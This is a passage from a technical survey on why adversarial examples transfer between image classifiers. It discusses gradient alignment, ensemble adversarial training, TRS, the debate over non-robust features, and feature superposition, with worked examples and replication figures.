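Measuring boundary distances requires many predictions from both models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simpler measure from the models' gradients. For a small change δ, the target's loss L rises by about δ·∇L. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step on the source has length ε and follows the gradient of the source's loss L̂, so δ = ε∇L̂/‖∇L̂‖₂. Substituting this gives

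rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖∇L‖₂ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is called the gradient alignment. An attack made directly on the target has a cosine of 1, so the alignment is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that survives transfer.

For a linear target, a change of length ε moves the input towards the target's boundary by ε times the cosine between the change and the target's gradient. With ε = 5 and a cosine of 0.25, the input moves 1.25, which fools the target if the boundary is closer than that. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/28 in size, so a random change of length 5 moves the input only about 0.18 towards or away from the boundary, a seventh as far as the weakly aligned change.

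Under an ℓ∞ budget, the signs of the gradients' components matter instead. The target's loss rises by ε times the sum of its absolute derivatives, counted as positive at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign and negative where their signs differ, so agreement matters most at pixels that strongly affect the target.

Demontis and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They trained the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images, using linear models, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. Each type had a simpler and a more complex version, which usually differed in how strongly training penalised large weights.

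- *Target gradient.* For each type of learner tested with direct attacks, the simpler version had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool. This comparison works only within one type. The more complex logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest model to fool.
- *Alignment.* Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transferred to direct errors, as the formula predicts. Alignment also went with similarity between the changes found on the two models, but that is weaker evidence, because those changes are themselves built from gradients.
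- *Stability of the source.* Simpler sources produced examples that transferred better. When Demontis and colleagues retrained a complex source on different data, its loss at a given image varied more, so a search was more likely to follow some peculiarity of that one model.

They found much the same on DREBIN, where the search could only add features to an app.

Alignment predicts only the relative success of transfer, because the target's gradient size and distance to the boundary also matter. It can't be measured for a random forest, which has no useful gradient. Adversarial examples made on other models still fooled random forests on MNIST at small perturbation budgets. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 was enough to indicate an 8, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

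Two networks can have highly aligned adversarial directions before either has learned to classify images. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained two networks from different random starting weights to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Before training, their adversarial directions were almost at right angles. After one training step, the average angle was below 40°, although both networks were still at 50% accuracy. BenShmuel attributes this to the first weight updates, which were similar in both networks even when they saw different images.

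But BenShmuel subtracted any angle above 90° from 180°, so directions 140° apart counted as 40° apart. At 140°, a change that fools one network would make the other more confident. The result shows that the two networks quickly became sensitive along the same line, but not that they always responded the same way.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues' results pose a serious problem for the alignment account. The gradients of their five ImageNet networks were barely aligned, with average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between different networks. Yet a single step along the source network's gradient made the other networks misclassify 75% to 93% of the images.

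Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, 2024) suggest, based on this study, that different models may have similar weights only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, Liu and colleagues measured gradients, not weights, and a cosine of 0.02 is not negligible for high-dimensional inputs. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude.

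With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 23 grey levels per pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 35. By the formula above, this change moves the image 0.7 towards the target's boundary, even at a cosine of only 0.02. That would often be enough to cross the boundary, since DeepFool's average changes on two ImageNet networks are roughly 0.5 and 0.4 for an image of medium brightness. Noise of the same length would move the image only about 0.09, and the smaller changes, of about 1.25 grey levels, would move it only 0.04. Both figures fit the low success of noise and of small changes in the same study.

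This calculation assumes that the target's gradient stays the same over a distance of 35, which is very unlikely. Liu and colleagues instead explained transfer by the shape of the boundaries. For one photograph, they mapped the labels that five networks gave across a plane containing the gradient of one of them, VGG-16, and a random perpendicular direction. Each network labelled the photograph correctly only in a small central region, and the edges of the five regions nearly coincided.

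The map also shows that moving the image backwards along the gradient at first makes VGG-16 more confident in the correct class, but still reaches the boundary much sooner than moving in a random direction. Gradient alignment alone cannot explain this. The networks seem to share directions in which their scores change quickly, whether the image moves forwards or backwards along them.

Curvature can produce transfer even when the gradients are perpendicular. Let the source be f(x) = 1 − x₁ and the target g(x) = 1 − x₂ − x₁². At (0, 0), the source's gradient is (−1, 0) and the target's is (0, −1), so their cosine is zero. A step of 1.2 in the direction that lowers f reaches (1.2, 0), where f = −0.2 and g = −0.44, so both classifications change. A step of 1.2 in the opposite direction also changes the target's classification. Without the squared term, g would still be 1 at both points.

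*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) provides independent evidence that gradients at the original image can mislead. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, the change from a single gradient step had an average cosine of only 0.13 with the change from a longer search. Using half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient raised the network's error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%. Two networks' gradients may therefore align poorly at the original image but better a short distance away. However, the random step made examples transfer less well, so a gradient that works better against the source network is not necessarily better aligned with the target's.

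### Why chosen labels rarely transferred

Targeted examples rarely transferred in Liu and colleagues' tests. Those made on one network always produced the chosen label there, but did so on another network in only 0% to 4% of cases. Larger changes, of about 31 grey levels, hardly raised that rate.

An untargeted example only has to leave the region of the correct class, while a targeted one has to reach the region of a particular class. In the plane Liu and colleagues mapped, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. The networks' maps also agreed less at greater distances from the photograph. When examples made with VGG-16's gradient fooled two networks, the networks gave the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time. This is far more often than chance but too rarely for reliable targeted transfer.

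Searching for adversarial examples on four networks at once improved both untargeted and targeted transfer. Untargeted examples with changes of about 17 grey levels fooled the fifth network on 94% to 100% of images. Targeted examples with changes of about 30 grey levels produced the chosen label on 11% to 46% of images, depending on which network was left out.

If aligned gradients explain transfer, using several source networks should improve it. When five gradients have pairwise cosines of 0.02, the sum of any four has a cosine of about 0.04 with the fifth, twice that of a single source. Searching on several networks helped so much that the failures with a single source must have been partly due to a weak search, rather than entirely to a fixed limit on what the networks share.

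### Training against other models' examples

Changing a model during training is a stronger test than comparing existing models. If transfer depends on nearby boundaries, then moving the target's boundary farther from the inputs in the directions that fool other models should reduce transfer.

Ensemble adversarial training does this by adding adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues developed it because, in ordinary adversarial training with a single-step search, a network can lower its training loss by making its own gradients misleading, so that the search produces weak examples. The network cannot weaken examples made on a separate network in this way.

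They trained two types of ImageNet network with adversarial perturbations of up to 16/256. For each batch of images, they made the adversarial examples on either the network in training or one of the fixed networks. They then tested the trained networks on adversarial examples from three networks not used in training. The table gives error rates.

| Network and training | Clean images | Direct one-step attack | Strongest transferred attack |
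|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
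| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

After one-step adversarial training, transferred examples fooled the network more often than direct ones, a clear sign of gradient masking. Ensemble training reduced errors on transferred examples much further. The strongest transferred attack raised the error rate of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 by 6.8 points over clean images, compared with 24.8 points for the ordinary network. Transferred examples do not use the target's gradients, so masking cannot account for the reduction. The target's boundary must have moved in the directions that these sources use.

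The networks remained easy to fool directly. When the direct search began with a random step, their error rate was similar to the one-step adversarially trained network's, which was 64.8% for Inception v3. Like the dataset with the two added pixels, but with real photographs, this result shows that a model can have many adversarial examples nearby and still resist those made on certain other models.

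That resistance depends on how the attack searches for adversarial examples. The attacks in the table date from 2017, and the iterative ones transferred poorly. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) considers several defences that resist transferred examples but not direct attacks, and develops a search for examples that transfer to them. The training method also has modest drawbacks, since it needs more passes through the data and, as Wiyatno and colleagues note, slightly lowers accuracy.

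### Training for dissimilar gradients

Another intervention acts on alignment itself. *TRS* (2021) describes a way to train several networks that vote together, so that an example that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. It begins with a bound on the probability that a targeted example fools two models:

probability ≤ (average loss of model 1 + average loss of model 2) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

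Here ℓ is the lowest loss either model has for the chosen wrong class on any unaltered input, B is the greatest length of either gradient, S is the greatest cosine between the gradients over all inputs, and β limits how fast either gradient can change. A large β means the models can curve sharply. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

The square root comes from the angle between the gradients. If the gradients point in different directions, no change can point directly along both, and the best compromise lies halfway between them. When they are perpendicular, this compromise has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so fooling both models is harder but still possible.

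Suppose the two average losses add up to 0.1, ℓ is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. With identical gradients, the bound is 0.1/1.5, or 6.7%. Making the gradients perpendicular lowers it to 5.6%. Removing the curvature instead lowers it to 5.0%, and doing both lowers it to 4.4%. In this example, smoothness matters more than the angle. The bound is only a rough guide in practice, because S is a maximum over every possible input, which nobody can measure for a large network.

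The training method penalises the absolute cosine between the networks' gradients at each training image. Penalising the signed cosine would push the gradients in opposite directions, making the networks contradict each other. The method also penalises the greatest gradient length that PGD finds near each image, which encourages the networks to be smooth around the image as well as at it.

The table shows the accuracy of the voting networks on CIFAR-10 under direct attack. GAL is an earlier method that also penalises similar gradients, and DVERGE trains each network on images altered to exploit fragile patterns that the others use.

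| Training method | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Dissimilar gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dissimilar gradients, short gradients at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Dissimilar gradients, short gradients nearby (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Training only for dissimilar gradients looks effective against FGSM, which uses the gradient at the original image, but gives no protection against PGD at half the budget. This fits the curved example above, where perpendicular gradients at one point did not prevent transfer. GAL's networks also still shared adversarial examples, while DVERGE and the full method reduced transfer between their networks.

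The full method also better resisted adversarial examples made on separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.06, it kept more than 25% accuracy against these examples, while every earlier method tested fell below 6%.

These results suggest that low alignment at the original images is not enough to prevent transfer. How smoothness helps is less clear. Shorter gradients make each network harder to fool by any method, so accuracy under attack can rise even if the networks share just as large a proportion of their remaining weaknesses. *TRS* reports that both penalties are needed and that smoothness contributes slightly more, but testing whether smoothness also reduces the shared proportion would require dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same network.

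## Testing whether shared patterns in the data explain transfer

Two networks trained separately can still have close boundaries and aligned gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that this similarity comes from the data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that predicts the class, including patterns that mean nothing to people. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Two networks trained on similar data probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network also reverses them for the other.

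Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise in this way, only that many do.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature here is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let E stand for the average over the data.

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, which means that it correlates with the class.
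- A useful feature is robust if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, which means that it still correlates with the class after the worst allowed change to each input.
- A useful feature is non-robust if no γ ≥ 0 meets the second condition.

In one example, each image has two pixels. The first pixel, x₁, equals y in 90% of images and −y in the rest. The second, x₂, is always 0.1y. The features x₁ and 10x₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares them under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

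| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst change | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 90% | 90% |
| 10x₂ | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% |

Ordinary training favours x₂ because using it gives higher accuracy. A second network trained on similar images would also learn to use x₂, so the same small change would make both networks misclassify.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. If the directions are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its class mean divided by its variance. With class means of ±(1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.0025, the weights are 1 and 40. The ℓ2 distance from each mean to the boundary is then only 0.125, although the means are 2.01 apart. Adversarial training has much the same effect as adding variance in every direction, which reduces the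 weight on the second direction, where the means are closest.

The definition alone establishes little, because the score of any accurate but easily fooled classifier is itself a useful, non-robust feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous, since every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. If a third pixel, x₃, is always 0, then x₁ + 100x₃ equals x₁ on every image, but a change of 0.02 in x₃ is enough to reverse its sign. This fragility doesn't come from any pattern in the images. The explanation therefore has to be supported by experiments.

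### Keeping only what a robust network uses

Ilyas and colleagues built a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set to test whether changing the data alone can make an ordinarily trained network more robust.

1. Train a robust network by adversarial training.
2. For each training image x, start from another training image chosen at random.
3. Adjust that image by gradient descent until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to x.
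4. Give the adjusted image the label of x.

Patterns that the robust network does not use stay the same as in the random starting image, so on average they do not predict the new label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. They then trained new networks on each set with standard training and tested them on the original test images, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

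| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 0.25 | Under attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last two rows used the same training method, so the difference in robustness must come from the images. But at the larger budget, training on the rebuilt images gives less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training does.

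Under stronger tests, robustness is similar in ℓ2 but worse in ℓ∞. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and found 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reported a replication in which a network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

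### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations carry information about their target class. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training image. They used PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, to change each image until the network assigned it to its target class, then replaced the true label with the target. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

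They chose the targets in two ways. Random relabelling draws a class at random for each image. Fixed relabelling always uses the next class in the list, so every cat gets the same wrong label. They trained a new network on each set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as dogs and birds.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
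|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two-pixel example shows how a network can do better without seeing any correct labels. An image of class +1 is usually (1, 0.1). Lowering x₂ by 0.2 gives (1, −0.1), which gets the label −1. Across the new training set, x₂ still agrees with the label, so a network that relies on it will classify unaltered images correctly. Under random relabelling, x₁ doesn't help predict the new label. Under fixed relabelling, which here swaps the two classes, x₁ usually has the opposite sign to the new label, so a network that relies on x₁ would classify only 10% of unaltered images correctly.

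A network trained on the fixed set should therefore classify a test image differently depending on whether it relies on the faint patterns or the visible ones. The network assigned 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images to their true class and 16.2% to the next class in the list, which it would have chosen by relying on the visible patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

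Replications have reproduced the main result, though its size varies. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling. With fixed relabelling, Nakkiran obtained 33.2% for an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and 23.7% for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the ℓ∞ case, the network predicted the next class in the list 40.4% of the time, more often than the true class, so networks do not always rely mainly on the faint patterns.

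### Architectures that learn more are fooled more

If shared faint patterns cause transfer, an architecture that readily learns the source's patterns should also be easy to fool with the source's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-relabelled set made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. Architectures that reached higher test accuracy after training on the relabelled images were fooled more often, and this also held for targeted examples.

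This is the most direct evidence on transfer, but it consists of five data points and cannot separate the effect of the data from that of network design. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might both learn more from its perturbations and respond to them more strongly, whatever images the two were trained on. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that only some architectures may be able to learn the relevant features.

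### Leaked features and copied networks

A network trained on the relabelled images might be learning from visible patterns. In the two-pixel example, random relabelling removes any correlation between x₁ and the new label. But if the search also moves x₁ by 0.2 towards the target class, the correlation rises to 0.2, and a network can learn from that. With fixed relabelling, the correlation starts at −0.8 and rises only to −0.6, so a network that relied on x₁ would still learn the wrong association.

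*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images after random relabelling, and 6.8%, below chance, after fixed relabelling. The total accuracy for CIFAR-10 after random relabelling is 63.3% (Goh uses 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet), so leakage explains at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance. Leakage does not affect the 43.7% result for fixed relabelling, and Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the fixed set partly for this reason.

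In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that a network trained on another network's wrong labels is simply copying that network. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another test, a network trained on clothing pictures labelled by a digit classifier then classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly.

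These results show that wrong labels can pass on what a network has learned, even without perturbations. The fixed-relabelled set, however, needs the perturbations, because without them each label would depend only on the image's true class, and the new network would learn to predict the next class in the list.

A linear model shows how perturbations can carry a classifier from one network to another. Suppose the source has weights w of length 1, and each of n images x gets a random label t = ±1 and a change of εtw. A single training step from zero on the new set gives weights proportional to

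Σ t(x + εtw) = Σ tx + nεw

Because the labels are random, the terms in the first sum largely cancel, so its length grows only with √n, while the second term grows with n. For 50,000 images of length 30, which is typical of CIFAR-10, and ε = 0.5, the first sum has length about 6,700 and the second term about 25,000. The new weights therefore point mostly along w.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a related result for wide networks with one hidden layer. Under the paper's conditions, a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled images. The proof covers any data distribution, whereas the earlier proof in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* required training samples at right angles to each other. The newer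 proof still assumes two classes, an untrained last layer and infinitely small training steps, so it does not cover networks like ResNet-50.

The relabelling experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the theory's linear calculation does not depend on where w came from. A new network could equally copy a source that had memorised random labels. Wallace showed this with 32 randomly labelled random points in a plane. A new network trained only on the first network's adversarial examples recovered 23 of the 32 original labels, although there was no pattern to learn. Successful learning therefore shows that the perturbations contain what the source has learned. In the relabelling experiment, the new network also classifies images that neither network saw in training, which is the evidence that the source's learning includes real patterns in the data.

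### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran changed the search objective and found adversarial examples that do not fit the explanation. Each step lowers the source's loss for a chosen wrong class, as usual, and also lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the true class. The resulting image fools the source, but the other ten networks still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with them.

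| Budget | Search | Fools the source | Fools a new network | True class after relabelled training | Next class after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new examples almost never transfer, even to networks not used in the search, and a network trained on them learns only the visible patterns. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples use features and others don't, and that ordinary PGD happens to find the ones that do.

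Engstrom and colleagues accept this, and point out that it strengthens the link with transfer, because models also fail to learn from the examples that don't transfer. When they added Nakkiran's set to their comparison of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

The test may have a flaw. Lowering the other networks' loss for the true class may add faint patterns of that class to the image, which fixed relabelling then pairs with a wrong label. Those patterns might mislead the new network and make it fail, even if the image also contains some patterns of the target class. Random relabelling avoids this problem because the true class no longer predicts the label. When Crawford and colleagues tried it with Nakkiran's search, accuracy was 11.3%, close to chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD.

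Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if every pixel changes by 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different prediction for almost every test image when pixels changed by 0.01. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from overfitting.

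### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many ordinary PGD examples are of Nakkiran's kind. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in average output between clean images of the two classes, so a score near 0 means the perturbation affects only the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful examples scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

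This score cannot be used to test whether shared features cause transfer, because it identifies features by whether a perturbation affects other networks. The same figures would result if the copies' boundaries were a little farther away than the attacked network's.

Two other findings suggest that there are two kinds of adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples from Nakkiran's search kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually returned to the true class. The two kinds also respond differently to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. The method cut the share of low-scoring examples at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the smallest change that affected the features shared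 with other copies stayed at about 0.013 in ℓ∞, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

### Other training objectives

Li and colleagues ask whether the faint patterns are useful outside ordinary classification. They built one set of images from a robust classifier and another from an ordinary one, by the same method as Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on each set with three objectives that use no labels:

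- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image
- masked image modelling, in which the network fills in missing patches
- diffusion, in which the network removes noise from images.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, images built from the robust classifier gave at least 79.1% of the natural accuracy under every objective. Images built from the ordinary classifier gave as little as 30.7%, although they worked well for supervised training. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures. They transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied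 to one way of training rather than real features.

Despite the low scores, the faint patterns are still useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, which requires only that they correlate with the label. In the images built from an ordinary classifier, most of what is visible comes from a random starting image and is unrelated to the label. Training without labels does not favor the faint pattern over the obvious object, so the network's representation mostly describes the object.

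Shared training data is not enough to explain the transfer results, because two networks trained on the same images may learn different faint patterns. For adversarial examples to transfer, the networks also need similar objectives. This is consistent with the earlier result on digits with two added pixels, where two accurate models shared no adversarial examples.

### Entangled features

The experiments so far treat robust and non-robust features as separable. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021) propose that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than unrelated quirks of the dataset. They trained a network on images relabelled by a fixed rule and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only what a robust network uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should score below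 chance, because it had seen visible patterns only with wrong labels.

On CIFAR-10, the network scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on the robustness of the network used to rebuild the images. This is a small effect, since guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice chance if the classes are equally common. A network trained on randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images scored 21% to 23%, but the kind of leakage Goh measured could account for that.

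Entanglement would help explain why rebuilt images give so little robustness. Crawford and colleagues used attacks of size 8/255 on a network trained on such images, and found that over 90% of the successful examples also clearly affected other copies of the network. They conclude that the network had relearned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them. This finding also weakens Springer and colleagues' test, which relies on similar images, because a network can score above chance without any entanglement if some faint patterns remain after the rebuilding.

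### What would count against the explanation

If shared predictive patterns cause transfer, then a new network trained on adversarial examples that often fool other networks should learn something about unaltered images. The explanation would be weaker if networks learned nothing from examples that transferred well, or if an architecture learned a lot from relabelled images but was rarely fooled by the source's examples. Neither result appeared among the five architectures that Ilyas and colleagues compared, but a stronger test would need many more architectures, including some that differ greatly from a ResNet.

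A more decisive experiment would remove the predictive patterns by training two networks to memorise the same images, each with its own random labels. If adversarial examples made on one network still changed the other's answers far more often than noise of the same size, the networks' shared design or the structure of the images would be enough for transfer. BenShmuel's finding that two networks become sensitive along the same line before they can classify images gives some reason to expect this result.

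Networks from ensemble adversarial training resist examples made on other networks but are still easy to fool directly. If shared patterns explain transfer, these networks should rely on different fragile patterns, since their training penalised the ones other networks use. A tester could check this by perturbing images against such a network, relabelling them, and training an ordinary network on the result. If the new network classified unaltered images well, the remaining weaknesses would come from real patterns that ordinary networks don't usually use. If it learned nothing, the weaknesses would be more like Nakkiran's examples, peculiar to one network.

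## Testing whether shared internal representations explain transfer

Two networks can learn the same features from their training data and still store them differently. Several recent papers propose that how a network stores its features determines which small changes to an input fool it, and that adversarial examples transfer between networks that store features in similar ways.

In these papers, a "feature" is any property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's snout, whether or not it predicts the class.

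### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the layer's activations. Many researchers think of each feature i as a fixed direction vᵢ in the space of activations. The activations are then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input. If each direction has length 1, the next layer can read feature j by computing

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over the other features i)

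The sum is called interference. It is zero if the directions are all perpendicular, but a layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks could represent more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. This happened when the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Sparse features seldom appear together, so they seldom interfere, and a ReLU can remove the little interference that remains. When most features were present in every input, the networks represented only as many features as they had dimensions.

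For example, a layer can represent three features in two dimensions by using the directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the layer's activations with that feature's direction. If only feature 3 is present, with strength 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and the three readings are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Features 1 and 2 therefore have positive readings even though they are absent. A classifier that chooses the largest reading still identifies any feature that appears alone.

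An attacker can exploit the interference. Suppose the true class is whichever feature is strongest, so the input (1, 0, 0) belongs to class 1. Its readings are 1, 0 and 0.6. Changing the input to (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) changes the readings to 0.92, 0.56 and 1.00, so the classifier chooses class 3. But feature 1 is still at least twice as strong as each of the others, so the true class is still 1 and the new input is an adversarial example. The largest change was to feature 2, which is not evidence for either class 1 or class 3.

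With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the readings would equal the strengths, and the classifier's answer would change only when the true class did.

### The best perturbation for a linear bottleneck

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied larger networks of this kind. Each input has k groups of numbers, most of them zero, and the true class is the group with the largest sum. A linear encoder compresses the input x into m activations, h = Wₑx, where m is smaller than k. A linear decoder computes a score for each class, z_c = w_c·h. The networks were more than 95% accurate. Because the true class follows an exact rule, Stevinson and colleagues could check that a perturbation had not changed it.

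A change δ to the input moves the activations by Wₑδ. The lead of class t over class s therefore rises by

(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ = δ·Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). Entry i of that vector is vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), so the best change to input i is proportional to the dot product of its direction, vᵢ, with the difference between the two class directions.

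In the three-feature example, the encoder and decoder use the same directions. For a change from class 1 to class 3, w₃ − w₁ is (−0.4, 0.8), and its dot products with the three directions are −0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The change used above, (−0.2, 0.4, 0.2), is half of each dot product.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found under an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about 0. Adding a ReLU to the decoder gave the same results for the two larger sizes.

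This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. The vector Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the input gradient of the difference between the two scores, and in a linear network that gradient is the same at every input, so PGD should follow it whether or not the features interfere. An independent replication of these experiments confirmed this, finding that targeted PGD also matched the formula in networks with as many dimensions as classes, where the attacks failed.

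Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. When the networks had one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation budget they tried. The table shows accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.2 as they represented more classes in the same number of dimensions.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
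|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

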